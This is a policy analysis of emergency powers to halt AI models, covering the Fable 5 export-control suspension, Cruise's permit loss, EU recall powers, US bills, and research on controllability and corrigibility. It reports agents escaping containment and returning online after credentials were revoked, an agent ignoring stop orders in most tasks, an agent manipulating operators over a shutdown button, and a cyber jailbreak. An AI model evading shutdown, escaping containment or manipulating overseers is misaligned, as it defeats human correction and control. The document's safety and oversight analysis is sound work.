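The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request. It describes the jailbreak as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this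 standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, 19 days after the order.

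In return, Anthropic pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026) takes these terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests.

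### Law, reasons, evidence, proportion and appeal

Five tests help judge an order like this one: whether the law allowed it, whether the government gave its reasons, whether it disclosed its evidence, whether the order went further than the danger required, and whether anyone independent could reverse it.

The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in Harvard Law Review, points out that the regulation cited in the letter to Anthropic concerns military-intelligence uses by particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

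The order also treated the use of a model as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, but only if the technology itself is released. Fable users see the model's answers but never receive its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has often complained about this practice, which is called distillation.

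Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible on its face but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law does not clearly cover a model's users.

The government did a poor job of explaining its decision. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. It also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Sacks, a former official, offered an explanation, but this is a poor substitute for a signed finding that a court can examine.

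The government also disclosed very little evidence, and Anthropic had received only a verbal description of the jailbreak when it shut the models down. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of leading security experts also argued that less powerful models had the same issue.

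One of the models that reproduced the exploit was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Even if the ability was too dangerous for foreigners to have, the Commerce Department had no way to take it back from them.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying that it rested on an evaluation of the risks and that such assessments were CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

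Whether the order was proportionate depends largely on Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault. If he was right, the government had tried a milder remedy first. Even then, it could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique or to switch off Fable 5's help with security work until the company had repaired the classifier. The order instead removed a general-purpose model that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. It also removed Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners, who were using it to defend computer systems. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed for the repair.

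The order failed the appeal test most clearly. It had no expiry date and set no public conditions for restoring access, so Anthropic had to negotiate. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what the criteria for lifting the order were and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026), but the government lifted the order a week later. The export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law under which American courts review agencies, so a challenger must argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

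When the order ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review in the June executive order. The power to halt a model can therefore work as a power to refuse approval, even though no statute gives Lutnick the power to approve models.

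### Cruise and California's driverless-car permits

California already had a procedure before it suspended Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and deploying them to the public. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet there at the DMV's request.

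On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video at some meetings with officials, and that staff who knew about the dragging had let the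 video "speak for itself". The firm found bad judgement and hostility towards regulators, but no proof of a plan to deceive them.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its published grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a human at the wheel. It could also ask for a hearing, and the DMV gave it a list of steps for getting the permits back, but no date.

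This order does much better than the Fable 5 order on all five tests. The regulations already let the DMV suspend a permit for either of the reasons it gave, and Cruise had accepted those rules when it applied. The evidence was a video that both sides had. The suspension was severe, but it followed a serious injury and left Cruise a way to keep working on its software. Passengers could still use other taxis, including Waymo's driverless cars.

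Making honesty a condition of the permit also helped the DMV. Officials might have argued with Cruise's engineers for months about how often its cars would drag someone, but they could establish much sooner that the company had left the dragging out of its account. A regulator of AI models would benefit from the same condition, because it will usually know less about a model than the developer does.

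Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Two days after the suspension, it stopped its driverless service in every city. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never resumed driverless service in California. In financial penalties, Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted submitting a false report.

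The DMV still took three weeks to act after the crash, largely because it depended on the company for information. AI agents could do a great deal of damage in that time. Cruise's cars were also easy to find and take out of service, unlike copies of a model's weights.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has had the power to remove general-purpose models from its market since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, withdrawal prevents further supply, while a recall also aims to take back or disable what customers already have. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

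The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. If the documents do not show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office may then open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the case.

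The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The Commission can demand measures against such a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no matching threshold for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". This is strange, since a recall is the most drastic of the three measures. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, because a provider could challenge a recall in the EU's courts as disproportionate.

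The provider has the right to know the exact grounds for a measure and normally has at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. These rights would have addressed most of Anthropic's procedural complaints.

No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 had become public by early December 2026, so it is unclear how quickly the Commission can act. The power also applies only to models on the EU market, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's research prototype.

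### Emergency orders before Congress

Two bills in Congress would create a halting power designed for AI. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. After an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order steps proportionate to its nature and immediacy. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records and warn users as far as practicable, and officials would verify the shutdown, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights would let investigators study the model and let the developer restore it if the order was a mistake.

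The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Commerce Secretary. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing the case. The time limits and fines in the table's last column come from PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills.

| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
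|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | European Commission | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Trigger | A recall is "necessary and appropriate" | A covered incident has occurred | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Activities it can stop | Supply on the EU market | Running the model and giving users access | Development, internal use and deployment |
| Developer's chance to object | Normally at least ten working days beforehand | Petition to the department within 48 hours, answer due in five days; separate appeal to a federal court | Hearing, with appeal to a federal court |
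| Duration | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | About 45 days if provisional; up to 90 if final, renewable |
| Maximum fine for defying it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The Kill Switch Act covers four kinds of incident: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The definition could include fairly minor misbehaviour, so the requirement of proportionate action is very important.

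The bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred, so it could not have justified the Fable 5 order, which followed a demonstration by researchers. It also would not let officials act if they discovered a dangerous fault that nobody had yet exploited. The FRONTIER Act would allow action before any harm occurs.

The Kill Switch Act's deadlines resemble a rule in American aviation, but the Act sends a developer's petition to the same department that issued the order. When the FAA suspends a certificate immediately, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, whether there is an emergency. The Board must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the suspension does not apply while the appeal continues. Under the Kill Switch Act, the petition fails automatically if the department does not reply. The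 developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Models already on sale could apparently stay in use, but unless the bill exempts repairs, the ban on modification could stop developers from retraining them to fix dangerous faults.

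Representative Ted Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast, but the bill was still in committee in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, four short of the number normally needed to end debate on a bill.

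### Speed against due process

The case for acting fast is strongest for autonomous agents. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours, so a regulator that had to give ten working days' notice could not have acted until long after the attack was over. Brief secrecy can also be justified, because publishing a jailbreak's details before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* offers one reading in which the directive shows the system working as designed, with officials quickly using a broad power to prevent the spread of a sensitive capability.

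Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, compares control systems to the brakes that let a car go fast. He expects developers that can shut down their agents to win customers their competitors cannot. That may be true of a switch the developer controls, but customers may be less keen on one that an official can use without explanation, since their own business could suddenly stop.

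*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) objects that nobody knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than a formal one, under which officials would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. He writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation. But Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, and it made much the same complaint about the process. The R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets, warned that officials could now use export controls against any company that became inconvenient. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made that fear more credible when he celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

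Unexplained orders are also bad for safety. If Commerce found a real danger in Fable 5, other developers needed to know enough about it to check their own models.

Much of the conflict disappears if the government can halt a system first and justify the order soon afterwards. Suppose officials estimate a 5% chance that a suspected fault is real, and a real fault would cause $1 billion of damage a day. The expected damage is $50 million a day, so if a halt would cost users $20 million a day, officials should order it at once. If two days of testing then reduce the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day and they should lift the order. Officials therefore need a duty to review a halt as well as the power to order one.

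American federal judges already work this way. In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason.

### What a standing procedure would contain

A law could name one official who may order a halt, and it could list the grounds in advance, including a serious fault that nobody has yet exploited. It should cover tests and internal use as well as products. The official would choose the mildest measure likely to work, starting with blocking a technique or disabling one ability, then cutting off certain users, and finally stopping the whole model. Anyone who asked for a complete shutdown would have to explain why the milder measures were not enough.

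The developer would receive written reasons with the order, and the technical evidence within a day. If the evidence was classified, cleared staff at the company could see it. A public summary would follow once publishing it would no longer help attackers. The written reasons should also cover whether rival models have the same ability, since halting one of several equivalent products does little for safety and invites suspicion of favouritism.

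An order might last 14 days, with an independent decision within five days on whether the emergency was real. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the head of any federal agency with the power to overturn such orders, so it would be safer for a judge with access to technical advisers to make that decision. The government would have to prove its case again to extend the order. The order should also state what the developer must show to return the model to service, and who will test it. With those terms in the order, Anthropic could have started work on the right repair on 12 June without first finding out what officials wanted.

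Hospitals, electricity companies and others may come to depend on a model, so the law would need a plan for moving essential users to an older version. Anthropic kept its other models running in June, which must have softened the shutdown's effect. Developers could also practise stopping their systems under independent observation, perhaps twice a year, and record how long each shutdown took and which agents kept running. A drill would show, for instance, whether an agent could continue on another company's servers after the main service stopped.

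## What controllability means and whether it can be proved

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop a system, even when it is capable and its goals are imperfect. This is broader than what a shutdown drill tests, which is whether people can stop the system. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, give a definition that testers can apply to an AI agent. People must be able to interrupt, override, redirect and restrict the agent reliably while it runs, and it must still do its ordinary work when nobody intervenes, because otherwise an agent that never did anything would pass.

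Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent is controllable if the finance director can freeze a payment, change the rules or shut the agent down at any moment, and if nothing the agent does can take that ability away.

Controllability differs from obedience, because an agent that follows every instruction it receives will also pay a fraudster who emails it a convincing invoice. An aligned agent has the goals the company intended, but it might still ignore an order to stop because it has concluded, perhaps rightly, that the order is a mistake. A reliable agent makes few errors, but its error rate is little guide to how it will behave when somebody interrupts it. Containment limits what the agent can reach, for example by giving it an account that holds only $10,000. This caps the damage, but the agent may keep looking for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did in May. Controllability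 does not guarantee safety, since people also make unsafe choices, as *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) points out.

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent built on a model with ordinary safety training would obey explicit restrictions. Each of their 900 tasks combined a risky objective with a restriction, such as an order to stop or a ban on some action. An agent running on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, kept pursuing the forbidden result in 63% of the tasks. Two sets of publicly available safety add-ons reduced this only to 58% and 59%. The agent often acknowledged the restriction, added some cautious language and continued by another route.

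These rates don't predict how models behave in everyday use, because Li and colleagues generated many of the tasks with techniques for tricking models. The restrictions were also part of the text the agent read, and an operator could still have switched off its server. But the results suggest that a model can treat an order as one consideration among several, so a reviewer should prefer a stop mechanism that works without the model's cooperation.

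### A car told to stop

Saying that a system is "under control" can mean at least four things. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the words literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it believes a workout would do them good.

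A car cannot operate under all four kinds of control at once. A passenger who has seen smoke coming from the engine needs to get out now, but a car under aligned control might drive another ten miles to a rest stop, and its maker could still describe it as under human control. A developer that says an AI agent is under human control should therefore have to explain which kind of control it means.

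*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as a failure of implicit control or of control based on people's intentions, which Yampolskiy calls aligned control. It excludes explicit control because literal obedience can be dangerous, and delegated control because people have already given up the decisions.

That definition suits ordinary tasks. For an emergency stop, a reviewer should want something closer to explicit control, because a system that interprets the order may find a reason to carry on. The designers therefore have to define a safe stop in advance. For instance, an agent moving a hospital's records to a new database might need to undo the current transfer before stopping, so that no patient's file is split between the old and new databases.

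Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety, because they may give bad orders if they are in charge, and they have no control if a machine is in charge. He is considering the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he requires it to be completely safe. He accepts that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. Today's agents are somewhere in between, and a reviewer can find out whether a particular agent stops when told to without settling whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

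### Corrigibility

A corrigible system accepts correction, including shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires more than a working off switch. The system must tolerate people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assist those attempts. It must not deceive or manipulate people. It should repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

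A goal-directed system may lack this property, even without a fear of death, because it will usually achieve more of any goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal. After OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in July, the agents were back on the internet within days, apparently because getting online still helped them with their test.

One obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for doing its task and *c* points for shutting down when somebody presses a button, and there is an even chance of a press. The agent could reassure its operators, which would cut the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which would raise it to 90%. Either effort would cost it one point of its score for the task. Its expected scores are:

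- leaving the operators alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*
- reassuring them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*
- alarming them: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × *c*

If *c* is below 7.75, the agent does better by talking its operators out of pressing the button. If *c* is above 10.25, it does better by frightening them into pressing it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general when the reward for shutdown is too low or too high.

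Setting *c* at 10 removes both incentives in this example, because the agent gains nothing by influencing the decision. But an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no incentive to keep it working or to build successors that obey it. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions.

Their argument concerns agents that consistently maximise a single score. An agent built on a language model may not behave like that, and may have been trained to accept correction. The argument is a good reason to test for resistance, but it does not establish that every capable agent will resist.

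In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper from January 2026, Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility. The agent has five scores instead of one, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. No gain on the task can make up for a failure on any of the other four.

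Nayebi's model rules out highly autonomous systems because the agent must propose each action and wait for a person to approve it, and acting without approval counts as a failure. The guarantee for longer tasks is also very limited. Its conditions can hold only if the agent values a reward one step away less than a ninth as much as a reward now, and the upper limit on the chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with every added step. Even for a ten-step task, that limit is useless unless the agent has learned its priorities almost perfectly. Nayebi acknowledges that the work is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

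### The harm checker that nobody can write

A reviewer cannot fully avoid these difficulties by using a program to inspect AI systems and report whether they will do harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no such program can be right about every system.

The proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936 about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever. He showed that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day. The argument then has five steps.

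1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Give it any program and any input, and it always finishes and correctly answers whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that only calculates and has no connection to the outside world. Write a new program that first runs T and, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes. If T runs for ever, the harmful part never starts.
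4. Give the new program to the harm checker. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes. If the answer is "harmless", T runs for ever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T, and it could do the same for any other program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and finish if it found one. To judge the new program, the harm checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have studied since 1742.

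Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no procedure could reliably decide when to let it act.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program. It does not show that any particular AI system is dangerous or impossible to prove safe. The proof applies to ordinary software too, and engineers still prove useful facts about particular programs, including some that schedule trains.

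A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know". A public body with the power to refuse approval could do so whenever the checker gives that answer. If the checker's "safe" answers were always correct, the body would never approve a dangerous system by relying on them, though it would refuse some safe ones. Refusing a program whose safety depends on an unproved claim such as Goldbach's conjecture would do little harm.

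Developers can make controllability easier to prove by restricting the design. If an agent can communicate only through a filter that passes the words "yes" and "no", an engineer can check the filter without predicting what the agent will think. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, but they object that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. This is a serious objection to restricting everything about a system, but a developer may still be able to restrict what an agent does while leaving its reasoning general. Even then, people could come to harm by following a bad "yes".

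Time limits remove the theoretical obstacle. You can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for a million steps. An agent that has to stop after eight hours, on a computer with a fixed amount of memory, can in principle be checked the same way. In practice the check may require far too much computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible messages of 1,000 words, so nobody can test an agent on all of them. An agent can also do harm after its time is up if it has left code running on someone else's machine.

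Nayebi reaches a similar pair of results for corrigibility. No procedure can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, but an auditor can efficiently check whether an agent does so within a limited number of steps. The auditor needs a full description of the agent and its environment, which is feasible for a sealed test network but not for the internet. Nayebi says overseers can restrict the kinds of agent they allow, accept probabilities instead of certainty, or rely on incentives, detection and response. A public reviewer could combine these options.

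### Guaranteed Safe AI

The proof also assumes that somebody has defined harm precisely, which gives its harm checker a further advantage over any real reviewer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to making safety claims precise enough to prove. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure about. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

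One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification could list the pathogens it must never make, and the world model could describe how it turns instructions into DNA. The verifier would have to prove that no instructions can produce anything on the list. Another is an AI model that translates old software into a safer programming language. If the verifier proves that the new program does the same as the old one, nobody needs to understand the model that wrote it.

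Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Improvised tests rank at level 1 and standardised tests at level 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

The most important objection is that the world model used in a proof may leave something out. Suppose OpenAI had proved in April that its agents could not reach the internet, using a world model in which Artifactory only delivered software packages. Even if the proof had contained no errors, the agents would still have got out through a flaw that the world model omitted.

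Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of meeting its specification. With ε at one in 1,000, that minimum is about 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for highly autonomous systems, which take the most steps. An error rate of one in a million would raise the minimum for 10,000 steps to 99%, but somebody would have to justify assuming that error rate.

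They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every relevant way to fail. A better reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets a reviewer see those assumptions.

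*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, explains that a system that predicts accurately can still make unsafe decisions because of errors in what it observes, remembers or evaluates, and that these errors can persist when the system updates itself.

Writing the specification is also difficult. Engineers can write formal rules for a robot that must not collide with people. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because the harm depends on many facts about the person who receives the advice, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. Proving that an agent follows a narrow rule such as "connect only to these 12 addresses" is far easier than proving that it follows "do no harm", but it also guarantees much less.

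Proofs also take a lot of work, even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will do most of it. People would not have to trust those systems, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a finished proof. But a proof about software may not cover the hardware that runs it, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

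Progress since 2024 has mostly been on separate parts. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods for learning a world model with a measurable error and improving an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. But it still presents an agent that learns a formally verifiable model of its surroundings as a vision for the next generation. Yu is still working out which measurements are needed to connect a model's behaviour to safety in operation.

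Manheim and Homewood think that until provable world models exist, nobody can design controls that limit a system's failures when its context changes or its scope of action is unconstrained. That may be too strong, since a power switch can limit some failures of a system that nobody understands. But a guarantee needs a defined scope, which a general-purpose agent on the open internet lacks.

### What a reviewer can reasonably ask for

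A reviewer should ask for a bounded claim, which covers a stated system, use and environment, because demanding proof for every situation would amount to a ban. The table gives an example for a programming agent.

| Part of the claim | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the agent, with six named tools and at most 200 copies | Inspection of the running system |
| Use | Repairing the company's own software, for up to eight hours per task | Proof that the scheduling program ends every task on time |
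| Environment | One group of servers that can connect to 12 listed addresses | Proof that the network rules allow nothing else, plus attempts to break through |
| Stopping | The engineer on call can halt every copy within 60 seconds without the agent's cooperation | Repeated drills under observation |
| Correction | The agent follows a changed instruction and does not work around it | Statistical testing |
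| Assumptions | No copy holds a password for anything outside the servers | Continuous monitoring |

Proof is realistic only for the simpler parts, such as the time limit and the network rules. The claim about correction depends on how the model behaves, so its evidence is weaker, and the reviewer should make sure the other safeguards would still work if that claim were false. A developer can combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for the stated use.

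Manheim and Homewood say the developer must make such an argument. For each method of supervision, they want the developer to record which risks it addresses, what people do, which conditions it needs, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. They accept that no available method will be enough for some systems, in which case a reviewer with the power to refuse should do so.

A bounded claim holds only while its assumptions do, so someone has to notice when they fail. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a driverless car, monitors check whether conditions still match the world model, and a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules takes over if they do not. An AI agent could have similar monitors. If one copy contacted an unlisted address or obtained an unexpected password, the monitor would pause every copy, and the permission would lapse until the developer explained what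 happened. A monitor based on the assumption that agents would only download packages from Artifactory could have paused OpenAI's training runs on 8 May, when an agent first left a file there.

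## Judging controllability before a system is trained

A reviewer can test a finished agent by attacking it, running shutdown drills and counting how often it ignores orders. Before training there is no agent to test, so the reviewer has to rely on plans and on the behaviour of other models. Review at this stage still matters because a model can do harm while it is still learning. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level of a dangerous ability, but by then training has already produced that ability.

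Some of the evidence available before training is fairly solid. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a run will use and can show a reviewer the data, the practice tasks and the rules for scoring them. The reviewer can look for tasks that an agent could pass by cheating or could not pass honestly. The containment plan is the easiest part to test, because the developer can build the computer cluster first and attack it with the models it already has. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and it now thinks frontier training should be done without live internet access.

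Evidence about the new model's own behaviour is indirect because it comes from earlier models and smaller training runs, such as those OpenAI carried out in August while it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the smaller runs were meant to test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. A reviewer could use the same method by approving a run in stages, asking for results from the first 5% before allowing the next 20%. This takes much less foresight than approving the whole run, but it works only if a dangerous ability shows up at a checkpoint before the model can use it.

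A reviewer can test the system itself only after it is trained. By then the company has paid for the training and wants to use the model, and a thief could steal it.

### How accurate capability forecasts have been

Developers can forecast a model's loss very well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But on a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

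A reviewer cannot tell from a low loss which abilities a model will have. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, another name for loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next token was on average equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-4's to a choice among 2.5. That small change accompanied a large gain in reasoning. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years.

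Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more "transformative" abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A reviewer assessing an application to train a model to a loss of 0.69 would therefore know very little about how dangerous the model would be.

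Expert forecasters have also done badly, mostly by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, to predict several milestones. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In a review that year of this question and three benchmarks, the institute found that the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%.

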